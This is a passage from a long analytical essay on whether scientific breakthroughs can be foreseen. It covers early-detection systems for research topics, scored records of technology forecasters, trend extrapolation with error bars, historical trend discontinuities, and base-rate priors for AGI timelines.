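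Gracia also had months to improve the detector while already knowing the verdicts. To see how much of the result could be due to trying many methods, Gracia shuffled the verdicts 20,000 times and each time kept the best result across all the methods, which never exceeded 47 champions. This makes luck an unlikely explanation for 85, but the shuffling can't detect whether a method used data from after the date it was judging. Gracia found that a revised version of the detector had used data up to 2025 to judge topics from 2021, and that data included the later decline in Covid research. Without it, the detector's results fell sharply.

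Staff and software also add and correct PubMed records long after a paper appears, so a label created in 2019 can turn up on papers from 2006. Automatic labelling also causes errors. Gracia illustrates the detector with sofosbuvir, a cure for hepatitis C, but its abbreviation, "SOF", had been used for a fluid for growing embryos since the 1970s. Of 34 early records labelled as being about the drug, 26 were about something else.

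After Gracia checked for this, the detector dated the drug's rise to July 2011, when PubMed had only eight papers on it, all under a code name. The drug won US approval in December 2013. Gracia says a famous case chosen afterwards proves nothing. The case does show how little published work a detector may need, but also that others may recognise a drug's importance first. In November 2011 the drug company Gilead announced that it was buying the drug's developer for about $11 billion.

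Gracia also compared 16 molecules that failed with 109 that survived, and the strength of the early signal distinguished them no better than guessing (AUC 0.496). Like Arabi and Hutchins's model, the detector may show that a field is rising without showing which product will succeed.

#### Comparing the lists with research funders

Gracia compared the lists with the topics that eight research funders, including the NIH and the European Commission, had named most often in their grants. Between 21 and 36 per cent of the funders' topics became champions, compared with 71 per cent of those on the detector's lists. The comparison puts the funders at a disadvantage because they do not aim to predict growth in publications. Gracia's program also searched only for exact names, so it may have missed grants that described a topic in other words.

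But the NIH had supported 56 of the 63 successful topics before the detector first listed them, with a median lead of almost five years. It could do this because it funded so many topics, and those it supported succeeded at a rate barely above chance. Like novelty search in the maze experiment, a broad funder can preserve the steps that later prove useful without knowing which ones they are.

#### Verdicts in 2029 and 2030

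Gracia has sealed six lists, and two of them, bets 5 and 6, use exactly the detector that scored 85. Bet 5 lists topics as of June 2025 and is due for a verdict in early 2029. Bet 6 lists topics as of June 2026 and is due for one in early 2030. Gracia sealed both in October 2026, when fifteen months had already passed since the date of bet 5's list, but only three since the date of bet 6's.

If the success rate matches that of the past test, each list should contain about 14 champions, compared with between 4 and 5 by chance. If topics rose and fell independently, fewer than 1 per cent of random lists would contain ten or more champions, so even a single list could be strong evidence. In practice, a boom in one technique might lift several related topics together, which makes both very high and very low counts more likely.

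Gracia stated in advance what each outcome would mean. If the lists match the earlier success rate, the past test was fair. If they beat chance by a smaller margin, it was too optimistic. If they do not beat chance, Gracia promises to publish that the earlier success was an artefact. The seal prevents Loxyn from changing the lists or the verdict rule later, but it won't make it possible to tell why the lists did well or badly. Gracia also has a financial interest in the answer.

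Willis has proposed a prospective test of whether early detection is useful. The NIH would identify about 30 topics flagged between 2018 and 2023, choose half at random, and fund those for ten years at a cost of about $300 million a year. Random choice would separate the effect of the funding from the promise of the topics. But if nine in ten flagged topics lead to a breakthrough anyway, as the past test suggests, extra funding could raise that share only slightly. The experiment could then mainly show whether funding brings breakthroughs sooner, and 15 topics in each group may be too few to measure that.

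### Can a combination be foreseen before anyone makes it?

Methods that predict combinations might work before people build on an idea, because they can flag two concepts that no paper has yet joined. Don Swanson, an information scientist, did this by hand in 1986. Some papers had reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go cold and numb, have unusually thick blood. Swanson was the first to connect these findings, and he suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small clinical trial later found that it helped some patients.

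Swanson foresaw an idea that nobody was working on. His prediction was specific enough to test, so making it was much of the discovery. The newer programs usually produce only a pair of labels and a score. A forecast that "quantum annealing" and "logistics" will appear together does not include a method for applying quantum annealing to logistics.

The programs also depend on what people have already done in related areas. Two concepts get a high Adamic–Adar score when researchers have connected both to the same third concept, and Fenoaltea's signal comes from thousands of inventors gradually adopting similar language. Gracia describes another system, AUGUR, which uses growing collaboration between older topics to predict new topics in computer science before they have names. All these methods can give earlier warning than a count of papers on the new topic, but they still rely on many people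 already moving towards it.

A 2019 study by Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues came closer to foresight. They trained a model on 3.3 million materials science abstracts and used it to rank materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity. The top fifty were eight times as likely as a random material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years, but only three times as likely as a random material with a non-zero band gap, a basic electrical property that useful thermoelectrics generally have. These figures count materials that researchers went on to study, whether or not they worked well.

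Some advances don't combine concepts in a new way. Researchers had used attention in translation programs since 2014, so "attention" and "machine translation" were already linked when the transformer appeared in 2017. The transformer's main innovation was to leave out the recurrent network, and a program that searches for new links would not detect a removal, however important. Such a program also can't predict a link to a concept that doesn't exist yet, such as Turing's universal machine before 1936. Maillart and colleagues mention that breakthroughs may appear as new concepts, but their program predicts only links between existing ones.

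### Growth and prizes as measures of importance

The tests all need a measurable proxy for importance, and most use rapid growth or a prize. Growth is easy to count and can be measured within a few years, but fashions and emergencies also produce it. Research on Covid grew enormously and then shrank, and Covid was one of the detector's three failures in Gracia's test. Gracia acknowledges that some champions may be old subjects under new names. Researchers could also create growth by relabelling their work if they knew that growth attracted grants.

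A three-year limit also excludes advances that take longer to matter. The method for making graphite oxide published in 1958 would have failed Gracia's test for decades, until the discovery of graphene made it useful. The laser would probably have passed in the early 1960s, when physicists were publishing many papers about it, but this would have given no indication of the glass fibre needed to transform telephone networks. Growth in a scientific literature can show that researchers find a subject productive, but not what the rest of the world will come to depend on.

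Prizes are a better guide to lasting importance, because committees usually wait until others have used a discovery. But prizes come late and cover only certain fields. The HIV questionnaires helped patients and activists argue for better treatment, yet Willis found no significant award for the people who developed them. A method trained on prizes may therefore learn the preferences of committees as well as the importance of discoveries.

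Both measures also count far more successes than a search for decisive advances would. Major scientific prizes go to several discoveries every year, and Gracia's rule makes about 1 in 70 topics a champion. If only one champion in a hundred proved decisive, about 1 in 7,000 topics would be decisive. Even a list of twenty topics that were all champions would then include a decisive advance only about one time in five, unless the detector could also distinguish decisive champions from the rest.

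## The track record of long-range technology forecasts

Most people who forecast technology decades ahead describe what machines will be able to do by some year, without saying which invention will make it possible. Their forecasts are less specific than those of early-detection systems, which try to pick out particular lines of research. Popper's argument allows such long-range forecasts, and anyone can check them once the year arrives.

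### Scored collections

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of technologists and futurists to judge the list. The panel considered fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Kahn and Wiener correctly expected pocket telephones, but also expected human hibernation and artificial moons that would light large areas at night.

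About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. Albright argues that these forecasts did better because computing was already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could rely on that continuing. Kahn and Wiener did not need to foresee the microprocessor, which Intel began selling in 1971.

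Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a more favourable verdict in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources published around the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had built and tested the system, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technology again did best. Those on sensing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those on weapons, protection and vehicles.

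Part of that gap arose because the forecasters contradicted one another. The lowest average, 0.50, was for nine forecasts about weapons that fire at visible targets. One forecaster expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on aircraft or vehicles. Two forecasters also disagreed about electromagnetic guns. About half of those four forecasts were bound to fail.

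Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to check the predictions of people who were not famous for having been right. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three leading science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Arb's staff searched 475 files, about a third of that non-fiction, and judged whether each prediction had come true.

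In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that people in 2014 would use their telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983, but only a handful of probes had landed there by then. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's poor. Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), summed up the three as not great but not terrible.

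A software engineer graded the predictions of people on Wikipedia's list of futurists, and the most accurate of those whose predictions were specific enough to score got 10 per cent right. One magazine article had credited Ray Kurzweil with 86 per cent accuracy. The engineer read the same list of predictions literally and found 4 of the 59 gradable ones correct.

| Forecasts | Number | Years ahead | What counted as success | Result |
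|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, judged by Albright's panel | 100 | 33 | Good and timely | Under 50% |
| Military technology, scored by Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 | A working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Asimov, scored by Arb | 66 | 30 or more | Correct, leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses | 44% |
| Clarke, scored by Arb | 325 | 30 or more | As for Asimov | 47% |
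| Heinlein, scored by Arb | 67 | 30 or more | As for Asimov | 32% |
| Kurzweil, graded strictly | 59 | Mostly 10–20 | Correct as literally written | 7% |

### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the spread comes from how the ratings are counted. If Arb's ambiguous cases and near misses count as wrong, Asimov's rate falls from 44 to 35 per cent, Clarke's from 47 to 40, and Heinlein's from 32 to 28. For Kurzweil, how the ratings are combined matters even more. When volunteers rated 105 of his predictions for 2019, 12 per cent of their ratings were "true". But the volunteers often disagreed, and only three predictions had an average rating closer to "true" than to "weakly true".

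Graders also have to decide what vague forecasts meant. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The first satellite launched only eight years later, but Arb marked him wrong because the passage is about an elderly aunt who lives on the Moon, so it seems to mean travel for ordinary people. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to assess. They also turned cautious statements, such as one that a system might be possible if research went well, into unqualified predictions that it would exist.

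Differences in how academic studies treat deadlines probably explain much of their disagreement. Kott and Perconti compare their result with a 2013 study in which Fye and colleagues found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Fye's team required the event to happen within 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed only if the event came between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti asked whether the system existed by 2020, so one that had appeared in 2005 also counted.

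These percentages don't mean much without a base rate for similar predictions. Some of the military forecasts described machines that engineers were already building. One predicted a combat aircraft with tilting rotors, although the V-22 Osprey, which has them, had first flown in 1989. Karnofsky notes that many of Clarke's correct predictions amounted to saying that progress would be unexciting.

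Arb tried to allow for this by grading each prediction's difficulty. Heinlein got 1 of 17 difficult predictions right. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions (48 per cent of 21 and 58 per cent of 24) than on all their predictions. Since difficult predictions should fail more often, either the samples were too small to show the difference, or the graders misjudged the difficulty because they knew what had happened.

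All these scores leave out the technologies that forecasters failed to mention, which is the most serious gap for someone worried about a decisive advance. Forecasters could be right about 76 per cent of what they predicted and still have overlooked the technology that mattered most. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this gap, and warn that a country could face a catastrophic surprise from a weapon it did not anticipate. To measure such misses, someone would have to list the important technologies of 2020 first and then check how many of them the forecasters of the 1990s had named.

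#### Which parts of the forecasts came true

The scores mostly measure whether forecasters knew what would come. They are weaker evidence of whether forecasters knew when, because most of the science fiction writers' predictions had no clear date, and Arb generally gave these the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Of the predictions Arb could mark right or wrong, only 18 were difficult, purely technical and clearly dated. Eleven of those were right, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

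The studies barely test whether forecasters could identify the invention that would make a predicted technology possible, because the forecasters seldom named one. Asimov, for example, described what a telephone's screen would show but not how to make one small enough to carry.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The futurist Patrick Dixon later foresaw roughly how far the cost of telephone lines would fall but misjudged the effect. He expected households to install many lines, but they bought mobile phones instead.

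Wise also found that expertise made little difference. The software engineer who graded the futurists concluded instead that accurate forecasters knew their subject deeply. The engineer's best example was a set of Microsoft memos from the 1990s in which executives foresaw that the web browser could rival Windows as a base for other programs. But the engineer chose these forecasters from memory, knowing they had a good record. Wise's finding is better evidence, although it concerns a period when technical fields were less specialised.

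### Right about the product, wrong about the date

In 1987 the writer Stewart Brand published a book about the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Nicholas Negroponte and others were designing future uses for computers. Gwern Branwen's essay *Timing Technology* compares the lab members' expectations with what happened over the next three decades and finds them remarkably accurate. Much of what they described became ordinary, including fast internet connections and powerful pocket computers. Yet few of the people who later grew rich from these ideas appear in the book.

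The company General Magic was working on small, networked touchscreen devices by about 1990, and it failed. Smartphones took off in the second half of the 2000s, and most of the success went to Apple and Google. An analyst Branwen quotes had expected the boom in 2004 and was "disappointed over and over again" before it came.

Video calls took even longer. Visitors to the 1964 New York World's Fair could try a videophone, but the product did not catch on, and people later said this was because nobody wanted to put on make-up before a call. In 2012 Branwen watched an aunt use an iPhone to video-chat with her daughter half a continent away. Branwen concludes that the early machines had not been good enough.

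Branwen blames bottlenecks for the poor timing. A smartphone needed a good screen, a battery, a fast network and cheap chips, so it could not be built until the last of these was ready. If a product needs five independent parts and each has an 80 per cent chance of being ready by a given year, the chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A forecaster can therefore be rightly confident about each part and still get the date wrong.

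Branwen's argument is persuasive about smartphones, but it is not a scored test. Branwen did not count how many of the lab's ideas came to nothing, and a prediction without a deadline can never be proved wrong. Virtual reality, for example, is another idea that Branwen says people had decades too early. Facebook agreed to buy the headset maker Oculus for over $2 billion in 2014, but headsets have since sold to enthusiasts without becoming part of most people's lives. Nobody can yet tell whether the early forecasters were wrong about the date or about the product.

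### Extending a trend, with error bars

Albright recommends looking for sustained trends, which forecasters can extrapolate without knowing which inventions are coming. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treated the cost of a technology as a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

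Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, because each year's change starts from wherever the cost had got to the year before. To forecast the cost τ years ahead, one measures the average change over the past m years and continues it. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of the forecast is approximately:

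K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks after the forecast is made. The τ²/m term comes from errors in measuring the past trend, and it becomes the larger term when the forecast horizon (τ) is longer than the past record (m).

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including transistors, plastics and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from various past dates, each using only the previous six years of costs and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that the shocks are not independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. They added a correction for this.

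Their main example is the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Over the previous 33 years, μ had been −0.10 and K had been 0.15. The forecast for 2030 works like this:

1. The horizon τ is 17 years, so the middle forecast is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or about $0.15 per watt in 2013 money.
2. For independent shocks, the expected squared error is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or about 0.58.
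3. The correction for related shocks raises this to about 1.07, which gives a standard deviation of 1.03 on the logarithmic scale.
4. One standard deviation therefore multiplies or divides the price by e^1.03, or about 2.8. Two standard deviations give a 95 per cent range of roughly $0.02 to $1.18.
5. For the price not to fall at all by 2030, it would have to end up about 1.65 standard deviations above the middle forecast, which has a probability of about 5 per cent.

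This was a real forecast, and enough time has passed for a rough check. For 2024, the same method gives a middle forecast of $0.27 a watt and a range of about $0.06 to $1.28. Chinese factories were selling panels that year for around $0.10 a watt, or $0.07 to $0.08 in 2013 money. The price had fallen much faster than the trend but was still within the range. Manufacturers had changed their cell designs more than once since 2013, but the forecast did not require predicting those changes.

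The error bars are wide, and they may still be too narrow for a young technology. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave nuclear power out. But expert opinion was no more reliable in that case, since for several decades experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

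An *experience curve* relates a product's cost to the total quantity ever made, instead of to the date. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts from these curves were only slightly more accurate than forecasts from the date alone. The two methods' errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size.

### Why many small advances add up to a steady trend

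Suppose engineers are working on 100 improvements to a product. Each has an even chance of succeeding this year, and each success would cut the original cost by 0.2 per cent. On average, the cost will fall by 10 per cent. The standard deviation of each contribution is 0.1 percentage points, so if the improvements are independent, the standard deviation of the total is 0.1 × √100, or 1 point. The fall will almost always be between 8 and 12 per cent, although nobody can say which improvements will succeed.

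If the fall depended on a single improvement worth 20 per cent, again with an even chance of success, the average fall would still be 10 per cent, but the actual fall would be either zero or 20 per cent. In general, when N independent contributions each have mean a and standard deviation s, the standard deviation of their total as a share of its mean is s/(a√N), which shrinks as N grows.

If the 100 improvements were not independent, and each pair had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the total would rise from 1 point to about 4.6. A shortage of purified silicon had this kind of effect in the mid-2000s, raising the price of solar panels for most manufacturers at once, however good their engineers were.

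Averaging also fails when one contribution is much larger than the rest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to the transformer accounts for most of the gain in training efficiency since the LSTM. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have depended on somebody finding an advance that large.

### Single advances that broke a trend

Historical records can show how often a single advance has made a trend useless for forecasting. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends that the research project AI Impacts examined for sudden jumps. The project measured each jump in years of progress at the trend's previous rate. It took the difference between the new value and the value the trend predicted, then divided it by the previous yearly rate.

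Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at low temperatures, are a good example. From 1911 to 1973, the highest temperature at which any known material could do this rose from about 4 to 23 kelvin, or about 0.3 kelvin a year. In 1986 physicists reached about 35 kelvin with a new kind of ceramic, and in 1987 a related ceramic reached 93. At the earlier rate, the rise from 35 to 93 kelvin would have taken about 190 years.

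Grace reports ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress at once:

| Year | Event | What jumped | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of buildings | Building in stone on a new scale |
| 1858 | The ship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | A decision to build far bigger |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of messages across the Atlantic | Electric signals replaced ships |
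| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of messages across the Atlantic | Better cable and signalling |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | Very long-range artillery |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Aeroplanes replaced ships |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | A decision to build far bigger |
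| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | A new source of energy |
| 1958 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | Missiles replaced aircraft |
| 1987 | Yttrium ceramic | Temperature of superconductors | A new class of material |

Grace counts another five clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Including smaller and less certain cases, the total is 68 jumps of more than ten years, found in only 17 of the trends. These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts (2015) deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain large ones. The project treats its figures as a loose upper limit for similar trends.

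A single advance can break a trend, but most of the trends continued without one. The causes of the jumps suggest that many could have been foreseen from evidence outside the trend data. AI Impacts estimates that the first transatlantic telegraph cable equalled 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, because until then a message could cross the Atlantic only as fast as a ship. Extrapolating from ship speeds would not have predicted the cable. But telegraph lines had worked on land since the 1840s and under the English Channel since 1851, and the cable's promoters had raised money for it in public. The builders of the George Washington Bridge also knew years beforehand that its span would be nearly twice as long as the previous record.

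Jumps in measured trends don't always mark decisive advances. The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure as a passenger ship, though it later laid the 1866 cable, and the 1987 superconductor brought no comparable change to everyday life. Penicillin, by contrast, transformed the treatment of syphilis, but AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in the record of American deaths from the disease. An important advance can leave a trend unbroken if people adopt it gradually, or if it continues an improvement that earlier methods had begun. The study measures how often trends break, so it can't be used to count the decisive advances that didn't break one.

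### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament on long-term risks with 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with proven records on shorter-term questions. In 2025 it scored the questions that had come due. The table shows the average probability each group gave to AI progressing at least as fast as it did.

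| Outcome by 2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Level reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Level reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Level reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median forecast was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. Both groups described the right achievement and expected it eventually, but their dates were too late.

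One surprising result would not prove that a 2.3 per cent estimate was unreasonable. Four in the same direction are stronger evidence, but the mistakes are not independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all four results. In 2022 few forecasters could have described the large-scale reinforcement learning that later taught models to reason through problems, but forecasters could still have allowed for some unknown method of that kind.

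In an earlier contest, arranged by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in August 2021, professional forecasters predicted scores on four AI tests. They expected the best system to solve 12.7 per cent of the MATH problems by June 2022, but it solved 50.3 per cent. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, but slightly overestimated how well image-recognition systems would resist deliberate attempts to fool them. Participants in the 2022 tournament also erred in both directions, since they overestimated progress in making cheap hydrogen with renewable energy and in removing carbon dioxide from the air.

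The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the questions whose answers were known. The two groups had disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction by 2100, but the more accurate participants did not hold distinctive views on it. The short-term scores therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's forecast for the rest of the century.

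## What an unidentified breakthrough does to a forecast's probabilities

The forecasters in that tournament had to give probabilities for achievements without knowing which methods would produce them. Vinge had the same difficulty in 1993, which can make his essay look inconsistent. He expected the event that sets off the Singularity to surprise even the researchers involved, but he also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a deadline of "within thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely.

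### A range of dates without a named cause

Both of Vinge's statements can be true, just as a landlord with a hundred old boilers can be almost sure that at least one will fail this winter without knowing which.

Vinge was confident about the date mainly because computer hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades. He also saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain.

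A hardware trend gives a date only if someone can say how much hardware is enough. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032), a range slightly wider than his own. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, and another suspected they might be short by a factor of 10 billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap takes about 15 years to close and the second about 50. Vinge thought that if the larger gap was real, the Singularity might never come, because hardware progress would stall first.

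None of this requires knowing which experiment will work, but it does assume that somebody will soon find out how to use the hardware once it is good enough. The hardware trend is not evidence for that assumption.

### Adding up several routes

If the four routes are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding within some period, the chance that all four fail is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 18.5 per cent.

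That is far below Vinge's confidence. If "surprised" means that he gave his range of dates a 90 per cent chance, each of four independent routes would have needed about a 44 per cent chance of succeeding in that time. Several routes can't justify so much confidence unless each already looks promising.

The routes aren't independent either. Vinge noted that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and in his 1998 reply to critics he described an obstacle that all three might share. "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" was his name for the possibility that what software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Squaring that power would then only double what programs could do, and every attempt at a very large system would fail because of its complexity. Vinge did not claim that this was true, and admitted that he had not said how to measure what software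 achieves. But when he ranked the possible outcomes that September, he put failure to manage complexity second, behind a very fast takeoff.

The table shows the effect of such an obstacle if it would block the three computing routes completely and leave biology unaffected. Each route keeps its overall chance of 5 per cent, so the more likely the obstacle is, the higher the computing routes' chances must be if it does not exist.

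| Chance that the obstacle exists | Chance of each computing route if it doesn't | Chance that at least one of the four routes succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 17.9% |
| 80% | 25% | 16.0% |
| 90% | 50% | 13.3% |
| 95% | 100% | 9.8% |

In the last row, the three computing routes succeed or fail together, so they count as one. The loss is greater if the forecaster arrived at 5 per cent without considering the obstacle. A 50 per cent chance that the obstacle exists would then halve each computing route's chance of success, and the total would fall from 18.5 to 11.8 per cent.

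Vinge suggested a way to tell whether the obstacle was real. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if engineers kept building the largest systems by deterministic methods, but thought the Singularity was probably coming if they turned to unpredictable methods resembling biology. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that companies train instead of programming rule by rule, which is close to the second approach.

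### Hanson's complaint about timing

Most critics in Hanson's 1998 debate objected to the word "unknowable". Vinge settled for "less understandable", though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. Hanson then said that the central issue was timing.

Hanson thought most people would accept that superhuman machines might appear if our descendants kept improving their technology for another billion years. Vinge expected them within a few decades, and thought they would transform the world within a few years after that. Hanson saw little support for the idea that faster processors lead to faster progress. Growth had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had since become vastly faster without much effect on growth.

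Hanson wanted Vinge to defend these claims or let the group conclude that he had no coherent analysis behind them. Yudkowsky (1998) replied on the mailing list that Vinge was busy and that a supporter's analysis should count too. On 16 September Hanson gave up, writing that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing but was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". That criticism is a little harsh about the date of arrival, since the 1993 essay had given the hardware trend as a reason for it. It's fairer about the speed of what follows, which Vinge supported mainly by analogy with the rise of humans.

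### Two models that need no named breakthrough

A forecaster can turn ignorance of the breakthrough into a probability without relying on a hardware trend. The simplest model uses a constant *hazard rate*, h, which is the probability per year that an event occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet. Over a very short time t, the chance that nothing happens is about 1 − ht. Multiplying this over all the short steps in T years gives e^(−hT), so the chance that the event occurs within T years is:

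1 − e^(−hT)

If such events come once every 50 years on average, the annual rate h is 0.02. The chance of at least one is then about 18 per cent in ten years, 39 per cent in 25 and 63 per cent in 50.

In this model, past failure doesn't change the forecast. Someone who has waited seventy years for AGI gives it the same 18 per cent chance of arriving in the next ten as someone who has just started waiting. This is reasonable for radioactive atoms, whose decay rates physicists have measured, but nobody has measured the rate at which people invent AGI.

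The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered what to do when the rate is unknown. He imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far and wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. His *rule of succession* treats each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and begins by treating every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a research project, with each year as a trial, it works like this:

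1. After n years without success, the chance that the next year also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2).
2. If it does, the chance that the following year fails is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on.
3. Multiplying m of these fractions cancels most of the terms and leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).
4. The chance of success within m more years is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. By 2026 they had worked for 70 years without producing AGI, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 10/81, or about 12 per cent, that they will produce it in the next ten years. The rule gives a one-half chance of AGI within 71 years.

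### Davidson's refinement

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied Laplace's rule to the 64 years up to 2020 and got a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. He explained that this was too high because, before any research has taken place, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent within ten years, although ambitious projects hardly ever succeed that quickly. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91 to 99 per cent.

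Davidson's version has four inputs: the chance of success on the first trial, the date from which failures count, what counts as a trial, and how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial chance is 1/N and the last input has the value Davidson prefers, the chance of success within m trials after n failures is:

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice for N was 300, which gives a probability of 16/379, or 4.2 per cent, for AGI by 2036.

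Davidson chose 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to achieve. His list of 11 major scientific and technical advances had a median completion time of 75 years, but he allowed for the fields that failed and so weren't on it. Famous mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that they suggested a ceiling of about 1 in 130. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable.

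The main objection to such models is that their answer depends on the starting date and the *reference class*, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. The mathematics can't settle either choice. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020.

| Failures count from | First-trial chance 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 43% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
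| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1650, when philosophers began trying to express reasoning in symbols | 4.1% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The starting date matters a lot under Laplace's rule but much less in Davidson's version, because a few dozen failures hardly change a denominator that starts at 300. The reference class matters more, since with a 1956 start, moving from 1/100 to 1/1,000 cuts the forecast probability by a factor of six.

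A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated guide that Epoch AI published in 2022, made the more basic complaint that AI research has no clear "first trial", so giving one a probability is useless. Davidson's report addresses this by showing that a first-trial chance of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within 299 years, an opinion someone can hold without believing that research consists of separate trials. They still need a basis for that opinion, though, which leads back to the reference class.

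The result also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson's central figure for the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent when he counted years, 8 per cent when he counted researchers' working time, and 15 per cent when he counted growth in computing power. The last two are higher because he expected researchers' time and computing power to increase quickly. He averaged over these approaches, gave an initial weight of 10 per cent to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent.

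Davidson meant this as a starting point. He imagined someone who had lived in isolation since 1956 and had heard only how many researchers the field had, how much computing power it had, and that it had not yet succeeded. Anyone who has used an AI system in 2026 knows much more than that, so these figures should now carry little weight compared with direct evidence of what AI can do.

### Ignorance widens the range in both directions

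An unidentified advance could be a shortcut that brings AGI sooner than anyone planned, or a missing part that everyone has overlooked, in which case AGI will take longer.

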